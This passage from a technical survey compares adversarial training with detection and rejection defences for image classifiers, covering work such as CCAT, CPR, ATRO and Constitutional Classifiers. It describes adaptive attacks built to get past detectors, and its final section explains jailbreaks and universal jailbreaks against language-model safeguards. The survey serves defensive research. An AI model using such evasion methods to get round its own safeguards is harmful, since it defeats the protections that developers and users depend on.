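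The two classifiers without rejection lost accuracy at about the same rate as the limit grew. With rejection, accuracy fell more slowly in most tests. At very small limits it was even higher than on clean images, apparently because slight changes pushed the images into empty regions, where the system rejected them. That rise was due more to the attack than to the defence, since an attacker could have done better by leaving some images unchanged. At larger limits, the attacked images moved into the region of the wrong object and the system accepted them. A stricter threshold improved security considerably but also rejected more clean images.

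To find out why rejection stopped working, Melis and colleagues changed each training image by a Euclidean distance of 10, far too little for a person to see. Random changes of this size moved the network's features by 0.022 on average, and adversarial changes moved them by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. They concluded that a better final classifier could only reduce the problem, and that the network itself had to learn to keep small image changes from causing large feature changes. They did not train such a network, so although the experiment shows where rejection fails, it does not establish that adversarial training makes up for it.

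### An image-forensics filter beside a robust network

*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) combines the two defences on MNIST. Its detector comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. The detector predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, taking half the sum of the four that share an edge with it and subtracting a quarter of the sum of the four at the corners. It then averages the differences between the actual and predicted values, giving less weight to pixels in busy areas. It rejects an image if this average is above the highest found among 50,000 clean training images, and it rejected no clean test images.

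If every pixel in a patch is 0.2, the filter correctly predicts 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the centre. If an attacker raises only the centre to 0.5, it differs from the prediction by 0.3. If the attacker raises all nine pixels to 0.5, the prediction also rises to 0.5 and the difference disappears.

The table shows the share of PGD attacks that the filter caught on an ordinary network and on one adversarially trained at a budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

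| Test budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

The last column fits the argument for combining the defences, because the filter starts to work at roughly the budget where the robust network starts to fail. Schöttle and colleagues count a rejected attack as a success for the defence, and report that the combination was at least 96% accurate at every budget. The ordinary network with the same filter fell to about 50% at its worst. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, so there is nothing left to classify and rejection is the only sensible response.

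But the two defences also interfered with each other. At a budget of 0.2, the filter caught every attack on the ordinary network and fewer than 1% of those on the robust one. Schöttle and colleagues found that attacks on the robust network change more pixels, and more evenly, so each pixel can still be predicted well from its neighbours.

The attacks also weren't designed to evade the filter. Schöttle and colleagues argue that beating both defences with the same image would be very hard, but they didn't test this, and an attacker could simply add the filter's average to the loss. Their figures also need some caution, because they describe perfect separation of clean and attacked images from a budget of 0.31 but list a catch rate of only 13.7% at 0.33.

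### Deep Latent Defence

A year later, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, tested a combination against an attacker who knew about both parts. They adversarially trained a network, then attached small encoders to its first few layers. Each encoder condenses a layer's output into a short list of numbers, and is trained to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. For a new image, the detector finds the ten nearest training images in each encoder's space and counts how many belong to a class other than the one the network predicted. It rejects the image if the total across encoders is too high.

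A count of neighbours has no useful gradient. To work around this, their adaptive attack also pulled an image's encoded version towards the centre of the wrong class once the image fooled the network. The table compares this attack with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that fools the network. The maximum-change budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05, or about 13/255, on SVHN. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

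| Images | Attack | Network alone correct | Correct or rejected with the detector | Share of the network's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 91.2% | 97.6% | 72% |
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner's | 11.7% | 96.1% | 96% |
| MNIST | Adaptive | 92.7% | 95.6% | 40% |
| SVHN | PGD | 22.6% | 79.7% | 74% |
| SVHN | Carlini and Wagner's | 3.2% | 99.4% | 99% |
| SVHN | Adaptive | 28.9% | 51.3% | 32% |

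The two defences seem to complement each other against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The network had trained only on maximum-change attacks and failed against this one, but the detector caught nearly all of the errors. However, the attack was not designed to evade the detector, and Zizzo and colleagues limited their adaptive attack to maximum-change budgets. It is therefore unknown whether the detector would stop a Euclidean attack designed to evade it.

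In the adaptive attack on SVHN, the network's accuracy rose from 22.6% to 28.9% because the attacker put some effort into evading the detector. But the share of errors that the detector caught fell from 74% to 32%, so the attacker still gained overall.

The detector still helped. It rejected 10.0% of clean SVHN images, about four in ten of which the network would have misclassified anyway. Under the stricter measure, robust accuracy with detection, the SVHN result would be between 40% and 51%, well above the network's 22.6% without the detector. A better attack could well lower that result. For example, the attack targeted the centre of the wrong class, when any point surrounded by that class's training images would have been enough.

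Encoders on later layers added little, because an attacked image that fools the network looks more and more like the wrong class as it passes through the layers. Adversarial training did not remove the problem that Melis and colleagues found in the iCub.

### Whether larger perturbations are easier to detect

Schöttle et al. and Miller et al. both found large perturbations easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped Miller et al.'s detector peaked at a moderate attack strength, at about 13% when the attacker ignored the detector and about 25% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Melis et al., however, found that rejection worked at small perturbations and failed at large ones. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial perturbations should be as small as possible. Miller et al. reply that this criticism holds only for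 weak detectors that use nothing but the classifier's confidence.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the attacks use a larger budget. In Schöttle's test, PGD used it to raise the classifier's loss, and the bigger changes left more traces in the pixels. The attack on the iCub used it to move the image's features further into the wrong class, and the detector checked those same features. Miller's detector also checks features, but it compares them with a statistical model of each class, so it can probably detect an attack that produces features more extreme than those of genuine images.

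An attacker does not have to use the whole budget, so if the success rate peaks at 25%, it stays at 25% as the budget grows. It could go higher if the attacker chose the best strength for each image. Against Schöttle's combination, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could choose to use 0.33, where the filter caught few attacks.

A detector that reliably caught large perturbations would still be useful, because it would in effect limit the size of the perturbations an attacker could use. If it caught everything above 0.4, the network would only need to withstand perturbations up to 0.4. The filter's results suggest such a limit, but only for attackers who don't know about the filter.

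### The arithmetic of overlapping failures

Suppose an adversarially trained classifier misclassifies 45% of attacked images and a detector misses 20% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.45 × 0.20 = 9% of attacks succeed. If the classifier misclassifies every image the detector misses, 20% succeed. If it classifies all of those images correctly, none succeed.

These figures all describe a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who targets both defences can search for new images that beat them together, and may succeed more than 20% of the time. For instance, Vashagh and Razavi-Far first generate candidates with AutoAttack, then refine them with a version of PGD that accounts for the detector. If the attacker can evade the detector on every image that can fool the classifier, 45% of attacks succeed.

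The attack success rate cannot rise above 45%, provided that this is the classifier's true worst case, because a successful attack must also fool the classifier. If the detector failed in the same way beside an ordinary network, which nearly every attack can fool, almost every attack would succeed. The classifier's robustness therefore guarantees a minimum level of protection, which the detector may increase, though it also rejects some clean images.

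Yun and colleagues measured the overlap for their own detector. Under an adaptive attack, one adversarially trained classifier labelled 55.9% of images correctly and the detector caught 73.0% of attacks. If the two defences had failed independently, 11.9% of attacks would have succeeded, and if every attack the detector missed had also fooled the classifier, 27.0% would have. The measured figure was 16.9%. The detector missed 27% of all attacks but 38% of those that fooled the classifier, so multiplying the two failure rates would have underestimated how many attacks succeeded. With two weaker classifiers, fewer attacks succeeded than independence predicts, so failures don't always overlap this way. The detector caught only 21% to 23% of attacks under the direct attack described earlier, far below the 73% here, so this test is better evidence about overlap than about the detector's strength.

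### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They tried three combinations: the two image simplifications used in feature squeezing, a group of classifiers that each specialise in some of the classes, and three unrelated detectors, including Metzen and colleagues' subnetwork. The table shows the average Euclidean change that an informed attacker needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

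| Combination | Images | No defence | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer shades and smoothing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Fewer shades and smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| General and specialist classifiers | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks succeeded on every image in the first three rows, and people could not see the changes needed to beat the three detectors. Combining the simplifications also gained little over using the better one alone. Reducing the number of shades alone had raised the required change to 3.86 on MNIST and 0.95 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the combination's, probably because the search against that single defence missed some smaller changes.

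To attack the three detectors, He and colleagues combined the system into a single network with an extra class, "attacked", which scores highest whenever any detector flags the input. They then ran an ordinary attack to find inputs that the network would put in any other wrong class. The same construction works for a detector paired with an adversarially trained network, so adding parts to a defence doesn't by itself force the attacker to invent a new method.

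The detectors also tended to fail on the same images. Of the images made to fool Metzen's detector, 92% also fooled one that measures how typical an image's features are, and 51% fooled a separate network that takes the image itself as input. But only 18% to 21% of the images that fooled the feature-based detector fooled the other two. The two stronger detectors therefore added a good deal to the feature-based one, which added almost nothing to them.

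*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful, arguing that many diverse weak defences can complement one another, even though two or three image transformations cannot stop every kind of attack. Each defence is a classifier trained on images altered in a particular way, and the system combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Using many classifiers is unlikely to be enough on its own, though. He and colleagues broke the specialist system, which was designed with up to 21 classifiers for ten classes, by getting all the relevant ones to agree on the same wrong answer. Biggio and Roli warn that a badly combined group of classifiers can even be less secure than a single one.

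He and colleagues did not test any combination that included an adversarially trained network. Each defence they combined failed almost completely against an informed attacker, so the combinations had little protection to build on. An adversarially trained network still classifies many images correctly under such an attack. Their finding is therefore a good reason to doubt that a weak detector will add much protection to such a network, but the network keeps its own robustness.

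### Robust training as a help to the detector

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test the full combination. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier works beside an ordinary classifier. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of classifiers for particle physics, compares the two defences but does not combine them. With its detector, only 5% to 8% of attacks fooled the system, a lower share than with adversarial training. However, the attacks came from other training runs and did not target the detector.

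Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, provide evidence that adversarial training can make a detector more usable. Their detector looks at the margin, the gap between the network's highest and second-highest class scores. An attack that has just crossed a class boundary has a margin near zero, and a limited budget can carry it only so far beyond. If L is the most that the network's output can change per unit of change in the image, and c is a fixed constant, a successful attack within the budget ε has a margin of at most

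c × L × ε.

A detector that rejects every input with a margin at or below cLε catches every such attack, whatever method produced it. If cL is 4 and ε is 0.5, the threshold is 2, so the detector accepts a clean image with a margin of 5 but wrongly rejects one with a margin of 1.5. Adversarial training helps by enlarging the margins of clean images relative to L, so fewer fall below the threshold.

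On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the detector rejected 93.6% of clean images beside an ordinary network but only 32.2% beside an adversarially trained one, where it still caught at least 99% of attacks. Rejecting almost a third of clean inputs is impractical for most purposes. The guarantee is also incomplete, because nobody can compute a useful value of L for a standard network and the detector has to estimate it separately for each image. In tests on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues could prove detection for only 62% to 82% of the attacks. Adversarial training made this detector's task easier but made the task of Schöttle's pixel filter much harder, so the benefit of combining the two defences depends on what the detector measures.

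## Training one network both to resist attacks and to reject

A detector attached to a finished network has to work with the features that network has learned. Several methods instead train one system both to classify attacked inputs correctly and to reject those it can't. The natural baseline is an adversarially trained network that rejects an input when its confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class, is below a threshold.

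### A confidence threshold

Adding a rejection threshold to an adversarially trained network helps little by itself. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with the plain min-max objective and one with TRADES. They set each threshold to reject 5% of the clean images that the network classified correctly, and attacked with AutoAttack and a search for the most confident wrong answer. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the threshold raised robust accuracy with detection from 47.6% to 50.0% for the first network and from 48.7% to 50.0% for the second. At 16/255, it gave no benefit. With the threshold, the first network also classified fewer clean images correctly, 78.8% instead of 84.8%.

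The training explains why the gain is so small. The min-max objective rewards a network for giving the right class a high probability on attacked images, so the network learns to be confident on attacked images generally. When an attack succeeds, the network is often confident in the wrong class too.

### Teaching low confidence on attacked inputs

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, changed what the network should output on an attacked image. Ordinary adversarial training asks for the true class with probability 1. Their method, CCAT, asks for a mixture:

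target = λ × (true class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, ε is the training budget, and ρ, which they set to 10, controls how fast the target flattens as the change grows. With no change, λ is 1 and the target is the true class. At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so with ten classes the target probability for the true class is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.1 ≈ 0.41. At the full budget, the target is 0.1 for every class. Half of each batch is clean so the network still learns to classify. The training attack raises the probability of the most likely wrong class, because the system would reject a wrong answer that had low confidence.

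Low confidence is meant to extend to attacks not used in training. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network can reasonably be unsure almost everywhere, but can't sensibly extend high confidence in one class to every distant image, since some of those images belong to other classes. They illustrate this with two points of different classes exactly ε apart. Adversarial training requires confidence in both classes in the same places, so it must get one point wrong, while CCAT can classify both correctly and be unsure in between.

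The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with each threshold set to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images. The error rate counts only images that can get past the threshold. Both networks were trained on attacks that change each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8/255.

| Attack | Error, adversarial training with threshold | Error, CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Maximum change 0.03 | 59.9% | 68.4% |
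| Maximum change 0.06 | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean distance 2 | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 79.6% | 66.1% |

CCAT was much more accurate on clean images and much better against Euclidean attacks, though slightly worse against the kind of attack it trained on. But one result on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, should have raised doubts. The best single attack run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, while taking the most damaging of 84 runs for each image gave 39.1%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were close, at 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the gap to mean that CCAT is harder to break, but it could equally mean that the attacks kept getting stuck and that a better one would succeed more often.

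Chen and colleagues found a stronger attack. They targeted each wrong class in turn, tried several step sizes and kept the most confident result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT's robust accuracy with detection fell from 43.7% under the original attack to 27.7% under the new one. At 16/255, it fell from 38.2% to 8.8%. Both new figures are below those of the plain threshold. Chen and colleagues used only maximum-change attacks, so CCAT's advantage under Euclidean attacks may be real, but the evidence for it comes from the original attack, which proved too weak here.

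### Predicting whether the answer is right

An adversarially trained network classifies about half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so rejecting every attacked image would discard many correct answers. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), Pang, Zhang and colleagues therefore try to reject inputs that the network misclassifies, attacked or not.

They begin with the "true confidence", the probability the network gives to the correct class. A deployed system can't compute this because it doesn't know the correct class, but the measure shows how much a better score could achieve. Under ten-step PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 53.6% of images correctly. A threshold on ordinary confidence that kept 95% of the correct answers raised accuracy on the accepted images to only 57.2%. A threshold on true confidence chosen the same way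 raised it to 88.8%.

Suppose the network answers "dog" with a probability of 0.7. The true confidence is 0.7 if the picture shows a dog, and at most the remaining 0.3 if it shows a cat. Whenever ordinary confidence is above one half, true confidence is above one half for right answers and below it for wrong ones.

Pang and colleagues add a small second output to the network to estimate true confidence. It produces a number A between 0 and 1, and the system thresholds the rectified confidence:

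rectified confidence = confidence × A.

The ideal A is 1 for a right answer. For a wrong answer, it is the probability of the true class divided by the probability of the predicted class, which is at most 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 in the example. The network learns to classify attacked images and to estimate A for them at the same time. The extra computation is small because both outputs use the same features.

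Rectified confidence can still separate right answers from wrong ones when A is somewhat inaccurate. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and ordinary confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), rectified confidence is above one half for every right answer and below one half for every wrong one. With ξ = 0.5, A can be off by up to 0.25, and ordinary confidence must exceed two thirds. An answer of "dog" with ordinary confidence 0.7 would then have a rectified confidence of at least 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 if right, and at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475 if wrong.

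The proof assumes that A is accurate on the attacked image, but an attacker can search for an image that corrupts both the answer and A. When Chen and colleagues ran such a search on CIFAR-10, rectified confidence scored 48.8% at 8/255 and 11.3% at 16/255, compared with 50.0% and 10.5% for the plain threshold. They used 1,000 test images and trained each network once, so differences this small mean little. The second output seems to have added nothing against an informed attacker.

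### A learned rejection function

*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a separate function r(x) alongside the classifier and rejects x when r(x) is zero or less, rather than deriving rejection from the class probabilities. A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, a rejection a fixed loss c, and a right answer no loss. The paper develops the method for two classes, where c must lie between 0 and ½. If c were above ½, guessing at random would have a lower expected loss than rejecting, and if c were 0, the system could reject everything without loss.

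ATRO puts this penalty inside the min-max objective. The attacker looks for the change within the budget that incurs the largest penalty, which may cause either a wrong answer or a rejection. ATRO therefore penalises every rejection that an attacker forces equally, however small the change.

In the main image experiment, networks classified CIFAR-10 pictures as airplane or not airplane, with c = 0.3 and a training budget of 4/255. Under attack at 8/255, ATRO had an error of 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for a network that could reject but had no adversarial training. ATRO rejected only 3.8% of the images, so most of the improvement probably came from adversarial training, but the experiment did not include an adversarially trained network without rejection for comparison. Airplanes make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If the test kept that proportion, a system that always answered "not an airplane"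 would have had an error of 10%, lower than ATRO's under attack.

Kato and colleagues did make the missing comparison for simpler models trained on small tabular datasets. On one dataset, under attacks ten times larger than in training, adversarial training alone had an error of 23.7%, while ATRO had an error of 13.1% and rejected 15.1% of the inputs. Under attacks a hundred times larger, ATRO rejected nothing and had the same 55.3% error as every other method. The attack had apparently evaded the rejection function as well as the classifier.

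### One detector for each class

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) describes generative adversarial training (GAT), which trains a separate network to recognise each class. The cat detector, for example, learns to accept unaltered pictures of cats and reject attacked pictures of anything else. During training, the attack alters each picture of a dog or a ship to raise the cat detector's score. The training is called asymmetrical because the attack does not alter the pictures of cats.

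The system can use the detectors in two ways. It can run an ordinary classifier, then use the detector for the predicted class to check the answer. Or it can skip the classifier, choose the class whose detector scores highest, and reject the input if that score is too low.

A detector trained like this has to learn what its class looks like, because the training attacks remove easier clues. When Yin and colleagues attacked the second system on MNIST, the altered digits showed visible features of the target digit, whereas attacks on an ordinary adversarially trained network left patterns that people couldn't interpret. Running the attack for longer also did little to weaken the CIFAR-10 detectors. The first detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.922 after 20 steps and 0.920 after 500.

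When Tramèr and colleagues re-tested GAT's per-class detectors, the detectors kept some robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training provides. GAT also takes a lot of compute, since ten classes need ten adversarially trained networks. Yin and colleagues trained only one detector, for dogs, on a version of ImageNet with broader categories.

### Rejecting inputs whose label is easy to change

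Chen and colleagues propose a method that needs no new kind of training. Consistent prediction-based rejection, or CPR, takes an adversarially trained network and runs PGD on every input at test time:

1. The network predicts a class for the input.
2. Starting from the input, PGD takes a fixed number of steps to make that class less likely, without moving any pixel value by more than a small "consistency radius".
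3. If the network now predicts a different class, the system rejects the input. Otherwise it gives the original prediction.

PGD moves the input away from the network's own prediction, so the method doesn't need the true label. PGD has no random start here, so the same input always gets the same result. On CIFAR-10, the radius was 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, and PGD took ten steps.

In effect, the system rejects inputs close to a class boundary, as Tramèr's theoretical detector does, but its rejection zone is narrower and it uses PGD instead of an exhaustive search.

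### The theorem behind the method

A wide rejection zone catches more successful attacks but also rejects more images that the network would have classified correctly. Chen and colleagues describe this trade-off with two numbers. The zone extends a distance δε from the boundary on each side, where ε is the attacker's budget and δ is between 0 and 1. The other number, α, says how small a change has to be for its rejection to count as a failure. An image counts as an error in either of two cases:

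- Some change of at most αε makes the system reject the image or misclassify it.
- Some change of at most ε makes the system accept the image with a wrong label.

When α = 0, rejecting an image counts as an error only if the image is clean, so the measure is robust accuracy with detection. When α = 1, rejecting any image within the perturbation budget counts as an error, so the measure is ordinary robust accuracy.

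The theorem, stated for two classes, takes any classifier without rejection and adds a zone of width δε. The error of the resulting system at budget ε is no higher than the original classifier's error at budget

ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

Each part of ε′ comes from one way the defence can fail. If a change of at most αε takes an image into the rejection zone, the altered image is within δε of the boundary, so the original image is within (α + δ)ε of the boundary. An attacker with a budget of (α + δ)ε could have fooled the original classifier.

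Now suppose that a change of at most ε produces an image that the system accepts with a wrong label. The altered image is outside the rejection zone, so the classifier gives the same wrong label to everything within δε of it. Undoing a fraction δ of the change therefore leaves the label wrong. The resulting image is at most (1 − δ)ε from the original image, so the original classifier again fails at that budget. Tramèr's result is the case α = 0 and δ = ½, where ε′ is half of ε.

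Chen and colleagues give an example in which the zone extends a quarter of the budget on either side of the boundary. Suppose the budget is 8/255, so the zone extends 2/255 each way, and the classifier labels every clean image correctly, with each image at least 6/255 from the boundary. An attacker who uses the full budget on an image 6.5/255 from the boundary moves it 1.5/255 past the boundary. The original classifier would give the wrong answer there, but the new system rejects the image. Because every image starts at least 6/255 away, no attack can get more than 2/255 past the boundary, so none can get beyond the zone.

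The system also still accepts images after small changes. A change of 4/255 leaves the same image 2.5/255 from the boundary, outside the zone, and the system classifies it correctly. A change of 5/255 leaves it 1.5/255 away, and the system rejects it even though the original classifier would still have been right. In this example, the system classifies every image correctly after changes of up to half the budget, and never accepts a wrong answer after larger ones.

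Widening the zone to 4/255 would protect against wrong answers on images as close as 4/255 to the boundary. But a change of 3/255 would be enough to make the system reject the image 6.5/255 from the boundary.

### Results against informed attackers

The theorem assumes that the system can identify exactly which inputs lie in the zone. CPR has only PGD's estimate, so an attacker may find an image that lies near a boundary but whose label PGD fails to change. Chen and colleagues designed attacks to look for such images. The strongest attack raises the probability of a wrong class both on the attacked image and on the image that CPR's PGD search makes from it. That search has no simple gradient, so the attack computes gradients as if the search left the image unchanged.

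CPR on the TRADES network scored 61.5% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, which does not account for the rejection rule. The attack designed for CPR reduced the score to 57.2%, and combining all the attacks reduced it to 57.1%.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. The target for every threshold or radius was to reject 5% of the clean images that the network classified correctly, except in the rows without rejection and for the abstain-class network, which has no threshold to set. The clean column, calculated from the published accuracy and rejection rates, gives the share of all clean images that the system accepted and classified correctly. The abstain-class network uses the same idea as the certified detectors of Sheikholeslami and others, but it was trained with PGD and has no certificate.

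| Method | Clean images answered correctly | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Robust accuracy with detection, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| TRADES, no rejection | 82.1% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| Adversarial training with threshold | 78.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES with threshold | 78.3% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CCAT | 84.7% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
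| Abstain class | 86.3% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Rectified confidence | 78.6% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 80.5% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES with CPR | 78.0% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

Chen and colleagues report these results as losses. When rejecting an attacked image carries no penalty, the loss is one minus the score. CPR lowered the best loss from 0.500 to 0.429 at a budget of 8/255, and from 0.849 to 0.781 at 16/255. It is the only method in the table that clearly improves on a network without rejection, but it still fails on more than three quarters of the images at the larger budget.

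A rough calculation supports the result at 8/255. A rejection zone of 1.4/255 should let a network withstand attacks of 8/255 about as well as it withstood attacks of 6.6/255 without the zone. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 68.9% at 4/255 and 49.1% at 8/255. Linear interpolation gives about 56% at 6.6/255, seven points above the score at 8/255. CPR gained eight or nine points on its own networks.

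The most striking improvement was on MNIST, where networks trained at a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, faced attacks of 0.4. Without rejection, they misclassified every attacked digit, and a confidence threshold didn't help. CPR with a radius of 0.1 scored 90.4% on the network with plain adversarial training and 86.7% on the TRADES network. As in the quarter-budget example, the networks mostly withstand changes of 0.3, so a change of 0.4 can rarely get more than 0.1 past a boundary, which is the width of the rejection zone.

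CPR takes 22 forward passes per input instead of one, counting two for each of ten PGD steps and one for each of two predictions. The developer still has to train the network adversarially first.

### Attacks that force a refusal

Robust accuracy with detection counts rejecting any attacked image as a success, even if the change was negligible and the network would have answered correctly. But an attacker who wants to stop a service may succeed by causing rejections, without causing any wrong answers. For example, if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, somebody may have to take over.

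CCAT's results show that the usual measures can badly understate how easily small changes can make a network reject an input. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean digits and scored 75.5%, a good result for attacks larger than those in training. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, Chen and colleagues found a change of 0.02 or less that made it reject the digit.

CCAT's training target made it almost inevitable that the network would reject tiny changes. On SVHN, the confidence threshold was about 0.6, and with ρ = 10 and ten classes, the target confidence falls below 0.6 once the change exceeds about 6% of the training budget. On MNIST, 6% of the budget is less than 0.02.

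On CIFAR-10, changes of at most 0.4/255 made CCAT fail on practically every test image. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps of 1/255, so an attacker who has to upload such a file couldn't use those exact changes. But CCAT's training target already gives the classes nearly equal probabilities at changes of a few steps.

To include such refusals in the score, Chen and colleagues define a loss that charges more for rejecting smaller changes. A wrong answer costs 1, and rejecting a change of size r costs ℓ(r), which is 1 for a clean image and never rises as r grows. The attacker chooses whichever change within the budget costs the system most, and the total robust loss is the average of that cost over all images. They use two versions of ℓ:

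- The step loss charges 1 for rejecting any change up to a fraction α₀ of the budget, and nothing for larger changes.
- The ramp loss charges (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where a larger t makes the charge fall faster.

With a budget of 8/255 and t = 2, the penalty for rejecting an image changed by 2/255 is 0.75², or about 0.56. The penalty falls to 0.25 for a change of 4/255 and to zero for a change of 8/255. Unlike ATRO's fixed penalty, this one is larger for smaller changes, because rejecting an image that has hardly changed is less justified.

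The next table gives the total robust loss at the training budget, which was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. Lower is better.

| Images | Method | Rejecting attacked images is free | Step loss, α₀ = 0.1 | Ramp loss, t = 2 | Ramp loss, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.518 | 0.524 |
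| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.457 |
| MNIST | TRADES with threshold | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.095 |
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.168 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.972 |
| MNIST | TRADES with CPR | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.130 | 0.292 |

On CIFAR-10, CPR does best regardless of how the loss penalizes rejection. On MNIST, it does best only when the loss does not penalize rejecting inputs with moderate changes. Under the ramp loss with t = 1, which also penalizes those rejections, CPR's loss is three times that of a simple threshold.

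All these losses penalise rejecting a heavily changed image less than rejecting a slightly changed one. This makes sense if heavily changed images are harder to classify, but an attacker who wants to cause rejections has no reason to keep the change small. Both the step loss used here and the ramp loss give no penalty for rejecting an image changed by the full budget. The relevant measure against this attacker is the share of images that the system still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget, counting every rejection as a failure.

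By that measure, CPR loses little on CIFAR-10. With the TRADES network, the share is 45.9%, compared with 48.7% without rejection. For roughly 11% of the images, the attacker can force a rejection but not a wrong answer. On MNIST, the share drops from 89.3% to 0.4%. With a rejection zone of 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, the system is guaranteed to answer only if a digit is more than 0.4 from a boundary, and hardly any are. The zone that protects the system against wrong answers at 0.4 also lets an attacker with a budget of 0.3 force it to reject almost every digit.

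## The two defences in language models

A language model is sometimes supposed to refuse a request, whereas a system that refuses to label a picture has failed at its task. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with things like making a chemical weapon. A prompt written to get that help anyway is a form of evasion attack called a jailbreak.

Developers use both defences against jailbreaks. Adversarial training teaches the model to keep refusing under attack, while a separate detector blocks the prompt or cuts off the answer. In image classification, adversarial training is meant to produce the correct label, whereas a detector rejects the image without labelling it. Both defences lead to a refusal when a request is harmful, so rejection does damage only when the request was harmless.

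### Attacks without a perturbation budget

An attacker can rewrite the entire prompt, at any length and in any language, and researchers have no agreed distance for deciding when a change is too large. Methods and results that depend on a distance therefore do not apply, including robust accuracy within a budget, AutoAttack, certified defences of the kind described earlier, and Tramèr's proof about halving the budget. There is also no single correct label, because a model can refuse in many ways and can reveal a little or a lot.

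Two measures still apply: the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that work, and the false positive rate, which here means the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. The attack success rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, so adaptive attacks matter as much as they do for images.

A small budget also ensures that an attacked picture of a cat nearly always still shows a cat. Without such a budget, an attacker can reword a question until it is harmless, and the model's answer may then look like a successful attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by grading the answers. They put each forbidden question to a model without safety training. A language model turned its answers into a list of key points, and another compared the answer the attacker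 obtained with the list. An attack counted as successful if its answer scored at least half the unrestricted model's average. The most successful attackers mostly exploited flaws in the grading, using harmless rewordings or very long answers.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's paper on the successor system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two attacks to difficult science questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the defences this way may receive bad advice, but the difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

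### Training the model to resist

The min-max objective still describes the goal, but the search is over prompts instead of small changes to pixels. In practice, people or other language models look for prompts that succeed as attacks, which developers call red teaming, and the developer then trains the model to refuse them. Sharma and colleagues describe this as common practice for leading models, including Claude and Meta's Llama 3, but say that it leaves models open to universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more than a single bad answer because a non-expert would need help with many steps of a dangerous process.

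In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model on successful attacks and found that its resistance did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. Image classifiers also have trouble with unseen attacks, but the range of possible prompts is far wider than the range of pictures within 8/255 of an original.

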